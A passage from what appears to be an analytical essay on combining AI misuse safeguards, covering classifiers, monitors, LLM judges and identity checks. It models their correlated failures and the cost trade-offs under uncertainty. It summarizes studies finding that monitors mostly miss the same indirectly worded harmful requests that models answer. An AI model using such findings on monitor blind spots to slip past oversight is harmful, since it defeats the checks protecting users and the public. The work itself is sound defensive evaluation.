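For the invented pair, the joint miss rate is 0.3 × (1 − 0.6(1 − d)) = 0.12 + 0.18d, where d is the dependency. When d is 1, monitoring catches nothing that the classifier missed. The classifier leaves $1.5 million of risk and monitoring costs $500,000, so monitoring pays only if it removes more than a third of that risk. The joint miss rate must therefore be below 0.20, which requires d to be below about 0.44.

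The company could buy identity checks instead of monitoring. If identity checks and the classifier fail independently, that pair has an overall cost of $1.75 million. Monitoring is worth its price over a wide range of dependencies, but it is the best purchase only if d is below about 0.06, where the classifier and monitoring have a lower overall cost than the classifier and identity checks.

The rules don't allow a negative d, so they can't describe safeguards that cover each other's gaps better than chance, such as bans and identity checks. If monitoring stopped 24 of the classifier's 30 misses instead of the 18 expected by chance, d would be −0.33, and an analyst who entered zero would overestimate the pair's overall cost by $300,000.

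#### Checking the two directions against each other

An analyst could instead record how much monitoring shrinks the classifier's effect. If this dependency is d′, both descriptions must give the same joint miss rate:

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂(1 − d)) = (1 − e₂)(1 − e₁(1 − d′))

Both sides include the independent joint miss rate, (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂). Subtracting it leaves the extra joint misses caused by the overlap:

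(1 − e₁) × e₂ × d = (1 − e₂) × e₁ × d′

For the invented pair, 0.18d = 0.28d′, so a dependency of 0.44 in one direction means 0.29 in the other. Even complete overlap, with d = 1, gives a d′ of only 0.64. An analyst who entered 1 for d′ would calculate that 40 attempts get past both safeguards, although the classifier alone lets only 30 through. Analysts can also easily test expert judgement by asking for the dependency in each direction and checking whether the answers satisfy the condition.

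Researchers usually report the correlation between two safeguards' misses, written φ, instead of a dependency.

Joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + φ × √(m₁e₁m₂e₂)

When the overlap is greater than chance, these formulas give a correlation of φ = √(d × d′). In the eHealth case, the dependencies between the contract and the biometric check are 0.2 and 0.05, so the correlation is 0.1.

### Independently written programs

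Software engineers encountered correlated failures long before anyone stacked AI safeguards. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on each answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers from two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programmers worked from the same specification without communicating. In a million random tests, the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard places.

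Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial screening. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many made the same geometric mistake of calculating the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Using a different programming language often didn't help. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

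Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program with 10,469 failures, which two better programs can outvote. At the 95th percentile, which that program doesn't affect, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419. Voting therefore protected well against one unusually bad program but hardly at all against a mistake that many programs shared.

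*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve language models and 224 problems. It also inspects the faults manually, because counting overlapping failures doesn't show whether they share a cause.

Shared errors also matter when one model checks another's work. Ghanem reports a finding by Goel and colleagues that language models' mistakes become more correlated as the models become more capable. If that also holds for safeguards built from language models, dependency estimates from older models would be too low for newer ones.

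Dung and Mai ask a similar question about alignment techniques, which are meant to make AI systems behave as intended. They compare seven techniques against seven general conditions that might make a technique fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to accept worse performance for safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure conditions, though with notable variation. The analysis is theoretical, so it can't supply a joint miss rate, but it does give a reason to study a less reliable technique if its failures overlap less with those of the others.

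### How often AI safeguards miss the same requests

Few researchers have directly measured how often AI safeguards fail together, and most of the results date from the second half of 2026. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found only one earlier measurement for a stack of AI safeguards. Yang tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The last column below is calculated from the measured miss rates.

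| Pair | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 0.43 |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | About 0 |

Judges from different companies overlapped in their misses almost as much as judges from the same company. The result for the rules is based on only seven joint misses, and Yang cautions that it doesn't establish independence. A safeguard can also be weak even if it is almost independent of the others. The rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a set dealing mostly with cloud systems and other areas they weren't written for.

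A safeguard's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but they caught none of the harmful actions that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own but caught a few that the judges had missed.

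A judge's miss rate depends on how referrals are counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate is 1.4% if every referral counts as caught and 9.8% if none does. At a company with too few reviewers, the rate would fall somewhere in between, and the joint miss rates would change too.

#### Refusals and monitors

The model's own refusal is the first safeguard against many harmful requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether monitors catch the requests that a model would answer. The test used 647 harmful requests, each worded indirectly, directly and bluntly with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight tries, but only 12 of the blunt ones. Monitors also caught fewer of the indirect versions, so they tended to miss the same requests that the model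 failed to refuse.

The dependency between refusals and a monitor is 1 minus the ratio of the share of answered requests that the monitor flags to the share of all requests that it flags. The table gives both shares for the indirect wording and also gives the dependency for the direct wording.

| Monitor | All requests flagged | Answered requests flagged | Dependency, indirect wording | Dependency, direct wording |
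|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 4% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 21% | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 26% | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 47% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 55% | 0.07 | 0.47 |

For gpt-oss-safeguard, the dependency is close to zero with one wording and close to 0.5 with another, so a single number for this pair would be wrong for at least one kind of request.

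Of the 21 pairs of monitors, 15 also missed the same requests more often than chance predicts. The best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best pair missed 108, but it wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless requests instead of 1%. The best single monitor missed 116 when its threshold was loosened to allow the same 1.8% false alarm rate. Most of the apparent benefit of a second monitor therefore came from accepting more false alarms, which a company could have done without buying a second monitor.

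Training can reduce this kind of overlap. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, it caught 89% of the answered requests held back from training, up from 24%.

The failures reported in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) look closer to independent. Without a filter, a model answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts. The Jev filter, placed in front of the model, let through 22 of them, and the model answered 17. If the filter and the model failed independently, the model would be expected to answer about 16. But 22 prompts are too few to rule out a substantial dependency. With the filter, the share of harmless test prompts refused also rose from 1.2% to 10.8%.

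#### When the attacker adapts

All these tests send the same request to both safeguards, but a real attacker can tailor a different prompt to each. A study of such separate attacks can show whether the same harmful goals are achievable against both safeguards, but not whether one prompt would get past both.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* draws this distinction and tests seven safeguards around the model Vicuna-7B. When the researchers ran the same attack twice against the unprotected model, successes in the two runs had a correlation of 0.62, because some harmful goals are easier to achieve than others. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above this. A correlation of 0.6 between two safeguards' failures could therefore be wrongly blamed on their design, when much of it would exist without any safeguards.

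The researchers also attacked the assembled stack. Wherever the data allowed a meaningful comparison, more attacks succeeded than they had estimated from testing each safeguard separately. In one test, the stack also refused 83% of the harmless prompts, compared with the 60% they had estimated from the separate tests.

### Applying a measured overlap to other safeguards

Suppose the invented company has not measured its classifier and monitor together. Both use language models, so it borrows the result for Yang's two judges. It then has to decide which feature of that result would stay the same for its own, weaker safeguards.

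The judges have equal miss rates, so their dependency and correlation are the same, 0.43. They miss together 4.7 times as often as expected by chance. Yang prefers to calculate how many independent safeguards, each with the geometric mean of the pair's miss rates, would produce the same joint miss rate. For the judges, that number is 1.32.

| Feature assumed to stay the same | Joint miss rate for the invented pair | Overall cost |
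|---|---|---|
| Dependency of 0.43 | 0.197 | $2.09 million |
| Correlation of 0.43 | 0.217 | $2.18 million |
| Worth 1.32 independent safeguards | 0.247 | $2.33 million |
| 4.7 times the joint misses expected by chance | 0.56 | Impossible, since the upper bound is 0.30 |

Using only the classifier costs $2.10 million overall. The company would buy monitoring, by a narrow margin, if it used the dependency, but not if it used the correlation or the number of equivalent safeguards. The original measurement doesn't show which is right.

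Measuring the joint miss rate directly is better, and it may not take many tests. The company can send the same attacks through both safeguards and count how many get past both. If the true rate is 0.12, the company needs a margin of error of at most 0.08 to show that the rate is below the break-even point of 0.20.

Attacks needed = 1.96² × 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 0.08² ≈ 63

To show that monitoring is also a better purchase than identity checks, the company would have to distinguish a joint miss rate of 0.12 from one of 0.13, which takes about 4,000 attacks. Running that many would be a poor use of money, because the two options differ by only $50,000 a year at 0.12.

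### Models of shared failure

If a company can't test every combination, it needs a model of why safeguards fail together. The main options require different data.

| Model | What the analyst must estimate | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | How often one event defeats all the safeguards at once | Records of outages, red-team exercises |
| Shared difficulty | Each safeguard's miss rate for each kind of attack, and how common each kind is | Running the same attacks against every safeguard, records of use |
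| Interpolation | A correlation factor for the whole stack | Joint misses that the company has already measured |

#### A common cause

Reliability engineers often separate independent failures from those with a common cause. For instance, if the classifier and the monitoring team both depend on one system for storing conversations, a fault in that system could disable both. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives the following upper bound, where γ is the probability of such an event and ε₁ and ε₂ are the miss rates at other times:

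Joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂

Suppose 10% of harmful attempts happen while both safeguards are disabled. The classifier's overall miss rate of 0.3 already includes these attempts, so its miss rate at other times is (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9 = 0.22. For monitoring, the rate is 0.33. The joint miss rate is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22 × 0.33 ≈ 0.17, and the overall cost of the pair is $1.93 million. An analyst who used the overall miss rates of 0.3 and 0.4 in this formula would count the shared failures twice, get 0.21, and wrongly reject monitoring.

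If a common cause disables every safeguard with probability γ, adding more safeguards that it also disables can't bring the joint failure rate below γ. With Dung and Mai's ten techniques, a common cause that defeats all of them 1% of the time would raise the joint failure rate from one in ten billion to about one in a hundred. Removing that cause would then reduce risk far more than adding an eleventh technique.

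Shared causes of failure may be rare, and a company may have no record of the worst ones. Eslamimehr recommends estimating γ from red-team exercises and simulated changes in how people use the system.

#### Shared difficulty

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some attacks are hard for all of them to catch. Eckhardt and Lee developed this idea for N-version programming. In Ghanem's version, the rate at which two safeguards both miss an attack equals the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those rates, which measures how much they rise and fall together across kinds of attack.

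Suppose half of the harmful attempts are easy to detect and half are hard, and the two safeguards miss independently within each kind.

| Kind of attempt (all figures invented) | Classifier misses | Monitoring misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The joint miss rate is 0.16 instead of 0.12, so the overall cost is $1.9 million. If monitoring had the opposite strengths, missing 0.6 of the easy attempts and 0.2 of the hard ones, the joint miss rate would fall to 0.08 and the overall cost to $1.5 million. Littlewood and Miller showed that software versions deliberately developed with different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

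An analyst can put both cases into an annotated risk model by drawing easy and hard attempts as separate events and setting the dependency to zero for each. This avoids negative dependencies and lets the analyst model what happens when attackers learn. If they all switch to hard attempts, the joint miss rate rises to 0.30 even though the dependency is now zero. The company would need to watch the mix of attacks as well as the safeguards.

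The difficulty of real attacks has to be estimated. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* estimated the difficulty of each harmful goal from how often attacks on the unprotected model succeeded. Accounting for difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation among pairs of safeguards that didn't include the strongest one. Yang estimated difficulty from the mistakes of other safeguards and found that it explained between 32% and 62% of the extra joint misses, depending on which safeguards were used and how referrals were counted. Difficulty clearly matters, but we can't tell from either study how much overlap would remain between safeguards if all attacks were equally hard.

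#### Interpolating between independence and complete overlap

Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots and uses a shortcut to allow for correlated failures:

Joint miss rate = (product of the miss rates)^(1 − ρ) × (miss rate of the worst layer)^ρ

The correlation factor ρ runs from 0 for independence to 1 for complete correlation. In Patil's example, four layers have miss rates of 0.30, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05, whose product is 0.00045. If "worst" means the layer that lets the most attacks through, the formula gives 0.30 at complete correlation. This is impossible, because the four layers together cannot let through more than the 5% of attacks that the strongest layer misses. The result exceeds this upper bound whenever ρ is above about 0.72. Using the strongest layer's miss rate instead would keep the result within the bounds.

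Patil's published results don't match either version of the formula.

| Correlation factor | Published joint miss rate | Formula with the weakest layer | Formula with the strongest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |

The 8.2% also exceeds the 5% bound, so it is impossible with these miss rates, however the misses overlap. Even a corrected formula would be hard to use, because ρ isn't the ordinary correlation between two safeguards' misses. A company could find ρ only by fitting it to measured joint misses, which it could instead put directly into the risk model.

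Patil argues that layers based on ideas from different fields should overlap little. In a simulation with 416 harmful requests from a public collection, a layer that analyses meaning caught 295. An anomaly detector inspired by the immune system caught 70, but the first layer also caught all but one of these. The anomaly detector's dependency on the other layer was therefore about 0.95, probably because it used scores calculated from the same analysis of meaning.

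## Choosing when the effects are uncertain

A company that can't measure an effect or a dependency exactly can often give a range for it. The analyst can then repeat the calculation across the whole range and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Calculating with intervals

Tran and colleagues extend their rules to intervals. The analyst applies each rule to every value in the intervals and keeps the lowest and highest results. Suppose the eHealth service knows only that the dependency between its two network safeguards lies between 0 and 0.6, and that every other number is exact. With all six safeguards in place:

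Redundant connection's effect = 0.7 × (1 − [0 to 0.6]) = 0.28 to 0.70

Connection down = 30 × (1 − [0.28 to 0.70]) × 0.3 = 2.70 to 6.48

Interruptions = [2.70 to 6.48] × 0.8 + 3 × 0.9 = 4.86 to 7.88

Data losses = [4.86 to 7.88] × 0.8 = 3.89 to 6.31 in ten years

The overall cost of all six safeguards is then between $96,580 and $108,676. Without guaranteed service quality, the overall cost is $101,740, which lies inside that range, so the intervals don't show which set is cheaper.

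Network failures cause 2.16 to 5.18 interruptions and handheld failures cause 2.70. If the analyst may have counted some interruptions under both, the total is at least 2.70, the larger of the two lower limits, and at most 7.88, the sum of the two upper limits.

| What the analyst doesn't know | Overall cost without service quality | Overall cost with all six |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | $101,740 | $96,580 to $108,676 |
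| Dependency and overlap | $90,940 to $101,740 | $87,940 to $108,676 |

If every true input lies inside its interval, the true result lies inside the calculated interval. But each uncertain input widens that interval, and intervals contain no information about which values are more likely.

Intervals can also overlap when one set is always better. Suppose a data loss costs anywhere from $2,500 to $7,500, and the service has to choose between the redundant connection and service quality. With the second handheld, each leaves 7.92 data losses. The total cost of the losses and the network safeguard is $24,800 to $64,400 with the redundant connection and $34,800 to $74,400 with service quality. The ranges mostly overlap, but the redundant connection is $10,000 cheaper whatever a data loss costs. The analyst should therefore calculate an interval for the difference between two sets, because an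 unknown they share can cancel out. This doesn't settle whether to add service quality to the redundant connection, because that difference runs from a loss of $6,936 to a gain of $5,160.

The company in the invented deployment with three safeguards faces the same difficulty. Suppose it knows that identity checks have an effect of exactly 0.5 and monitoring exactly 0.6, but knows only that its classifier's effect lies between 0.55 and 0.95.

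| Safeguards in place | Lowest overall cost | Highest overall cost |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | $850,000 | $2,850,000 |
| Classifier, identity checks | $1,125,000 | $2,125,000 |
| Classifier, monitoring | $1,200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| All three | $1,550,000 | $1,950,000 |
| Identity checks, monitoring | $1,900,000 | $1,900,000 |

The company can rule out a set if its lowest possible cost is above another set's highest possible cost. This rule eliminates only the three sets missing from the table: no safeguards, identity checks alone and monitoring alone. It doesn't rank the other five, even though only one number is uncertain.

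### Simulation and the value of finding out

An analyst who is willing to assign probabilities to the possible values of each uncertain input can simulate the decision. The computer draws a value for every uncertain input, uses those same values to calculate the overall cost of each set of safeguards, and records which set is cheapest. After several thousand draws, the analyst can report how often each set was cheapest and its average cost.

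In the eHealth case, suppose every dependency between 0 and 0.6 is equally likely. Service quality is worth buying only if the dependency is below the break-even value of 0.256.

Share of draws in which it pays = 0.256 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 43%

Buying service quality loses $888 on average over ten years, so the service shouldn't buy it. If the service could learn the true dependency first, it would buy service quality only in the 43% of cases where it pays, and gain $2,580 on average in those cases.

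Value of knowing the dependency = 0.43 × $2,580 ≈ $1,100

A study of the dependency could be worth at most $1,100 to the service. Measuring the dependency would require a four-way trial, which would cost far more, so the service should decide without one.

The result depends on the chosen distribution. If the analyst were confident that the dependency lay between 0.2 and 0.4, service quality would be worth its cost in 28% of draws, and knowing the true dependency would be worth only about $160. The recommendation stays the same because the average dependency is 0.3 under both distributions.

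For the invented deployment, suppose every effect of the classifier between 0.55 and 0.95 is equally likely.

| Safeguards in place | Cheapest in | Average overall cost |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, monitoring | 50% of draws | $1,600,000 |
| Classifier | 27.5% | $1,850,000 |
| Identity checks, monitoring | 12.5% | $1,900,000 |
| Classifier, identity checks | 10% | $1,625,000 |
| All three | 0% | $1,750,000 |

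A set of safeguards can be the cheapest in many draws and still be a poor choice. The classifier alone is cheapest in more than a quarter of draws, but it costs so much more in the others that its average cost is $250,000 a year higher than the best set's. The classifier with identity checks is rarely the cheapest, but it never costs much more than the cheapest set. Knowing the classifier's effect exactly would save the company about $58,000 a year on average, so a good test that cost $20,000 would be worth running.

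Test results can also supply the distribution. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) does this for an AI model that detects weld defects in X-ray images. It compares relying on the model alone, paying an inspector £350 to check each image, and paying the inspector to check only the images where the model predicts serious damage. The researchers tested the model on 246 images and calculated a range of plausible error rates from the results. The model correctly classified all 60 images of one serious defect, but its expected error rate for that defect is still about 5%, because the method starts by treating all combinations of error rates as equally likely.

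If a safeguard blocks all 60 attacks in a test, the same method gives an expected miss rate of 1 in 62. In the invented deployment, this would leave about $81,000 of risk a year instead of zero. The distribution accounts for the small number of test attacks, but not for the possibility that real attacks differ from them. Di Francesco and colleagues also found that the cheapest approach depended on how common each defect was. If every defect were a crack, the hybrid would be preferable only when more than 87.2% of welds were sound.

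#### When estimates share an error

A simulation usually draws each effect independently, which is wrong if the estimates are correlated. For example, if one red team tested both the classifier and the monitor, and it was less skilled than real attackers, both estimates are probably too high.

Suppose the classifier misses either 10% or 30% of harmful attempts and monitoring misses either 20% or 60%, with the two rates for each safeguard equally likely. We also assume that, whatever the true rates are, the two safeguards miss attempts independently of each other.

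Joint miss rate if the estimates are independent = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

Joint miss rate if both are good or both are bad = (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.10

The average overall cost of the pair rises from $1.5 million to $1.6 million. If the company knows the effect of identity checks from another source, the average for the classifier with identity checks is $1.5 million in both cases. An analyst who ignored the shared red team would therefore consider the two sets equally good, although the one with identity checks is $100,000 cheaper on average.

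An error in the estimated harm per incident matters less because it scales every set's residual risk by the same factor. It can change which set is worth its price, but not which safeguards look more effective.

### Why a ranked list ignores correlation

Correlation can also affect the choice when safeguards act on different events. Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that if risk reductions are uncertain and correlated, working down a ranked list generally gives less benefit than choosing the best combination, because individual scores can't show how the options are related. Cox finds this weakness in scoring systems for terrorism, environmental hazards and software vulnerabilities.

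Suppose three measures cost the same and a company can afford two. A and B each have a 0.6 probability of removing 10 units of risk, but they rely on the same untested idea, so they succeed or fail together. C has a 0.5 probability of removing 10 units, independently of the others. Ranking the measures by cost per expected unit of risk reduction puts A and B first.

| Risk removed (all figures invented) | A and B | A and C |
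|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% |
| 20 | 60% | 30% |
| Average | 12 | 11 |

Together, A and C are half as likely as A and B to achieve nothing. However, A and B remove more risk on average, so a company that cares only about the average should follow the list. Cox's argument applies only if the company has a reason to care about more than the average.

A threshold is one such reason. If the company has to remove at least 10 units to make the risk acceptable, A and C succeed 80% of the time and A and B only 60%. Risk aversion is another. Let v be the value of removing 10 units as a fraction of the value of removing 20. A and C are better when:

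0.5 × v + 0.3 > 0.6, so v > 0.6

In other words, the first 10 units must be worth more than 1.5 times as much as the next 10. This could be true if a large loss would bankrupt the company. Keisler and Linkov (2011), in *Managing a portfolio of risks*, make the general point that a risk may be acceptable on its own but not when the organisation already faces a good chance of a large loss.

A company that is not risk-averse may also prefer A and C if the safeguards act on the same attacks, because the second safeguard then has fewer attacks left to stop. For example, if each safeguard halves the remaining risk when it works, and both work, the first removes half of the original risk and the second removes a quarter.

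Average risk remaining with A and B = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55

Average risk remaining with A and C = 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.525

A and C now leave less risk on average, even though C is less likely to work than B. Layered AI safeguards resemble this case much more than the one where benefits add up, so Cox's advice to diversify applies to them fairly widely.

Companies can't use investors' diversification formulas unchanged, however. Investors dislike assets whose returns vary a lot. A safeguard that prevents a $1 million loss in one year out of ten, and does nothing in the other nine, also has highly variable returns, but its benefit comes when the company would otherwise lose money. Keisler and Linkov note that such safeguards reduce the variability of the company's losses, so high variance in their returns can be desirable. In the example with A, B and C, the variability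 is undesirable because it comes from not knowing whether the safeguards work at all.

### The optimizer's curse

A company that picks the safeguard with the highest estimated benefit will also tend to overestimate that benefit. Suppose three safeguards each prevent $500,000 of harm a year, and the estimates are typically too high or too low by $200,000. The highest of the three estimates will probably be above $500,000, and the company will choose that safeguard. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

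*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their main examples. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The company would expect its chosen safeguard to prevent about $670,000, which is $170,000 more than it would actually prevent on average. With ten equally good safeguards, the average overestimate is 1.54 standard deviations, or $308,000.

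This follows from comparing the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate is zero on average, so the chosen option's is zero or more on average.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, but the reduction is smaller than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports an error in one of their simulations. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 they had published. The decision-maker still picks the best of these options 73% of the time.

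Positively correlated errors also weaken the curse, because a shared error raises all the estimates without favoring any one of them. Estimates for sets of safeguards often have correlated errors, since many sets contain the same classifier. A shared error could still make all the estimates too high, but that bias wouldn't come from selection.

The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse makes the estimate over-optimistic but doesn't make the decision bad. This is right when all the estimates are equally reliable, because the option with the highest estimate is then still the best guess. When some estimates are much less reliable than others, the curse leads to worse decisions too. In the blog post *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), titotal simulated a choice between charitable projects. Speculative and well-studied projects were equally good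 on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects would have saved nearly twice as many lives. A company that compares a new, barely tested safeguard with an established one faces a similar danger.

#### How large the problem is in practice

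Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, separated the effect of selection from that of general optimism in 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure. The chosen projects cost a total of $2.77 billion more than expected. About 24% of the overrun came from estimates being too low in general, and selection accounted for the rest. The split relies on a statistical model, since nobody knows what the rejected options would have cost. If the split is roughly right, correcting the general optimism would leave most of the overrun in place.

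Researchers often overlook this problem too. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*, and all but two of the papers evaluated their recommended policies with a method known to exaggerate the benefit in this way.

The curse also applies to whole sets of safeguards, and to estimates of how badly things could go. *Estimation of Downside Risks in Project Portfolio Selection* (Kettunen and Salo, 2017) shows that an organisation that chooses the best-looking set of projects will misjudge its chance of a poor result. A stricter limit on risk makes the chosen set safer, but it can widen the gap between the set's estimated and actual risk. The acceptance criteria in Tran and colleagues' procedure are such a limit, and sets with overestimated effects are more likely to meet them.

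#### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards what such options usually achieve, and pulls unreliable estimates further. It requires a prior, which is the analyst's view of the average and spread of true values before seeing any particular estimate.

Adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average

w = 1 ÷ (1 + (standard deviation of the error ÷ standard deviation of true values)²)

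Suppose safeguards of a certain kind prevent $400,000 of harm a year on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000. The company can buy one of two such safeguards, which cost the same.

| Safeguard (all figures invented) | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | w | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | $600,000 | $100,000 | 0.80 | $560,000 |
| Barely tested | $800,000 | $300,000 | 0.31 | $523,000 |

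The well-tested safeguard moves from second place to first. If the prior describes the true values correctly, the adjusted estimates are no longer too high on average, even for the top-ranked option. Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and Salo (2014), in *Optimal strategies for selecting project portfolios using uncertain value estimates*, found that this kind of adjustment also increases the expected value of the chosen portfolio. Kettunen and Salo give a version of the formula for correlated errors, which an analyst could use if one red team had tested several safeguards.

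The main difficulty is finding the prior, which can change the ranking. If safeguards of this kind prevented $500,000 on average instead of $400,000, the adjusted estimates would be $580,000 and $592,000, and the barely tested safeguard would come first again. A transport agency can base its prior on thousands of finished projects, but AI companies have hardly any measurements of how much misuse their past safeguards prevented, so their prior would be a guess. According to titotal's post, the charity evaluator GiveWell uses a simpler method for deworming programmes, multiplying the estimated benefit by 0.13 to allow for the chance that the original finding wouldn't hold up. An AI company could likewise discount effects that only one team had measured, although the size of the discount would be a matter of judgement.

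### Four rules that choose four different sets

People who agree on the numbers can still disagree about which safeguards to choose. If the classifier's effect is somewhere between 0.55 and 0.95, four reasonable decision rules lead to four different sets of safeguards for the invented deployment.

| Rule | Recommended set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | Classifier, monitoring | $1.6 million on average |
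| Lowest cost in the worst case | Identity checks, monitoring | $1.9 million whatever the classifier's effect |
| Smallest possible regret | Classifier, identity checks | At most $275,000 more than the best choice in hindsight |
| As low as reasonably practicable, up to $2 per dollar of risk removed | All three | $250,000 of risk remaining on average |

The worst-case rule doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. A company that follows it here gives up $300,000 a year on average to save $100,000 if the classifier turns out as weak as possible. The result is also very sensitive to the low end of the range. If the classifier's lowest possible effect were 0.60 instead of 0.55, three of the sets would tie, each with a worst case of $1.9 million. A company that uses this rule has to justify its most pessimistic number, which is often the one it knows least about.

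The regret rule compares each set with the best choice in hindsight. It suits a manager who will later have to defend the decision, but it also depends on the ends of the range.

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, is a principle in British safety regulation that Di Francesco and colleagues define as reducing risk until further reduction becomes disproportionate to the benefit. The $2 limit in the table is an invented example of what "disproportionate" could mean. If the company already has the classifier and monitoring, identity checks remove another $250,000 of risk on average for $400,000, or $1.60 per dollar of risk removed. They raise the overall cost but fall within the $2 limit. With a limit of $1, the company would stop at the classifier and monitoring, as the average-cost rule recommends. A higher limit makes sense when other people suffer most of the harm, because the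 company would otherwise be tempted to value its own savings too highly.

Ben-Haim discusses another approach, robust satisficing. The decision-maker sets a result that would be good enough, then chooses the option that can tolerate the largest error in the estimates and still achieve it. If the invented company wants to keep its overall cost below $1.8 million, the classifier with monitoring is the most robust choice, because it meets the target as long as the classifier's effect is above 0.65. If the target is $1.3 million, the classifier alone is the most robust, but its effect must be above 0.86. The company doesn't need probabilities to use this approach, but it has to decide what is good enough, which may be as hard as estimating them.

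The average-cost rule is the natural choice for losses that a company can absorb, such as small frauds, because good and bad luck even out over many incidents. The argument for ALARP or a limit on the worst case is much stronger for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because luck has no chance to even out.

### Is a rough number worse than no number?

Many people object that calculations like these make guesses look like measurements. A manager who sees "$1,600,000" may forget that it depends on an invented range for the classifier, and may be less alert to warning signs that the model leaves out. Di Francesco and colleagues quote a British regulator's 2009 review of the financial crisis, which partly blamed misplaced trust in complicated risk models: "Mathematical sophistication ended up not containing risk, but providing false assurance". Those models gave too little weight to extreme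 events and to risks that depended on one another, which are also the hardest parts of AI misuse to model.

A reader's comment on titotal's post quotes a related objection from GiveWell, which thinks it is a mistake to judge a donation only by an explicit formula whose inputs are mostly guesses. GiveWell says such estimates need a downward adjustment, but that people can rarely calculate the right one formally, and most who try adjust too little. It still treats cost-effectiveness as the most important single input when choosing programmes, but not the only one.

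The objection is strong against a single ranked list with one number for each safeguard. It is a weaker argument for using words instead, because verbal ratings also have errors. One common way to use them is a risk matrix, a table that combines a rating for frequency with a rating for severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, points out that many organisations use these tables although little research has checked whether they improve decisions. If "medium" means 1 to 10 incidents a year for frequency and $10,000 to $100,000 per incident for severity, two risks rated medium on both could differ a hundredfold in expected annual loss.

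| Risk (all figures invented) | Frequency | Severity | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 (medium) | $10,000 (medium) | $10,000 |
| Second | 10 (medium) | $100,000 (medium) | $1,000,000 |
| Third | 11 (high) | $10,000 (medium) | $110,000 |

The matrix gives the first two risks the same rating, although one is a hundred times as large as the other. It also rates the third risk above the second, although the second is about nine times as large. Someone who preferred the matrix because the frequencies were uncertain would still have to decide whether each frequency was above or below 10.

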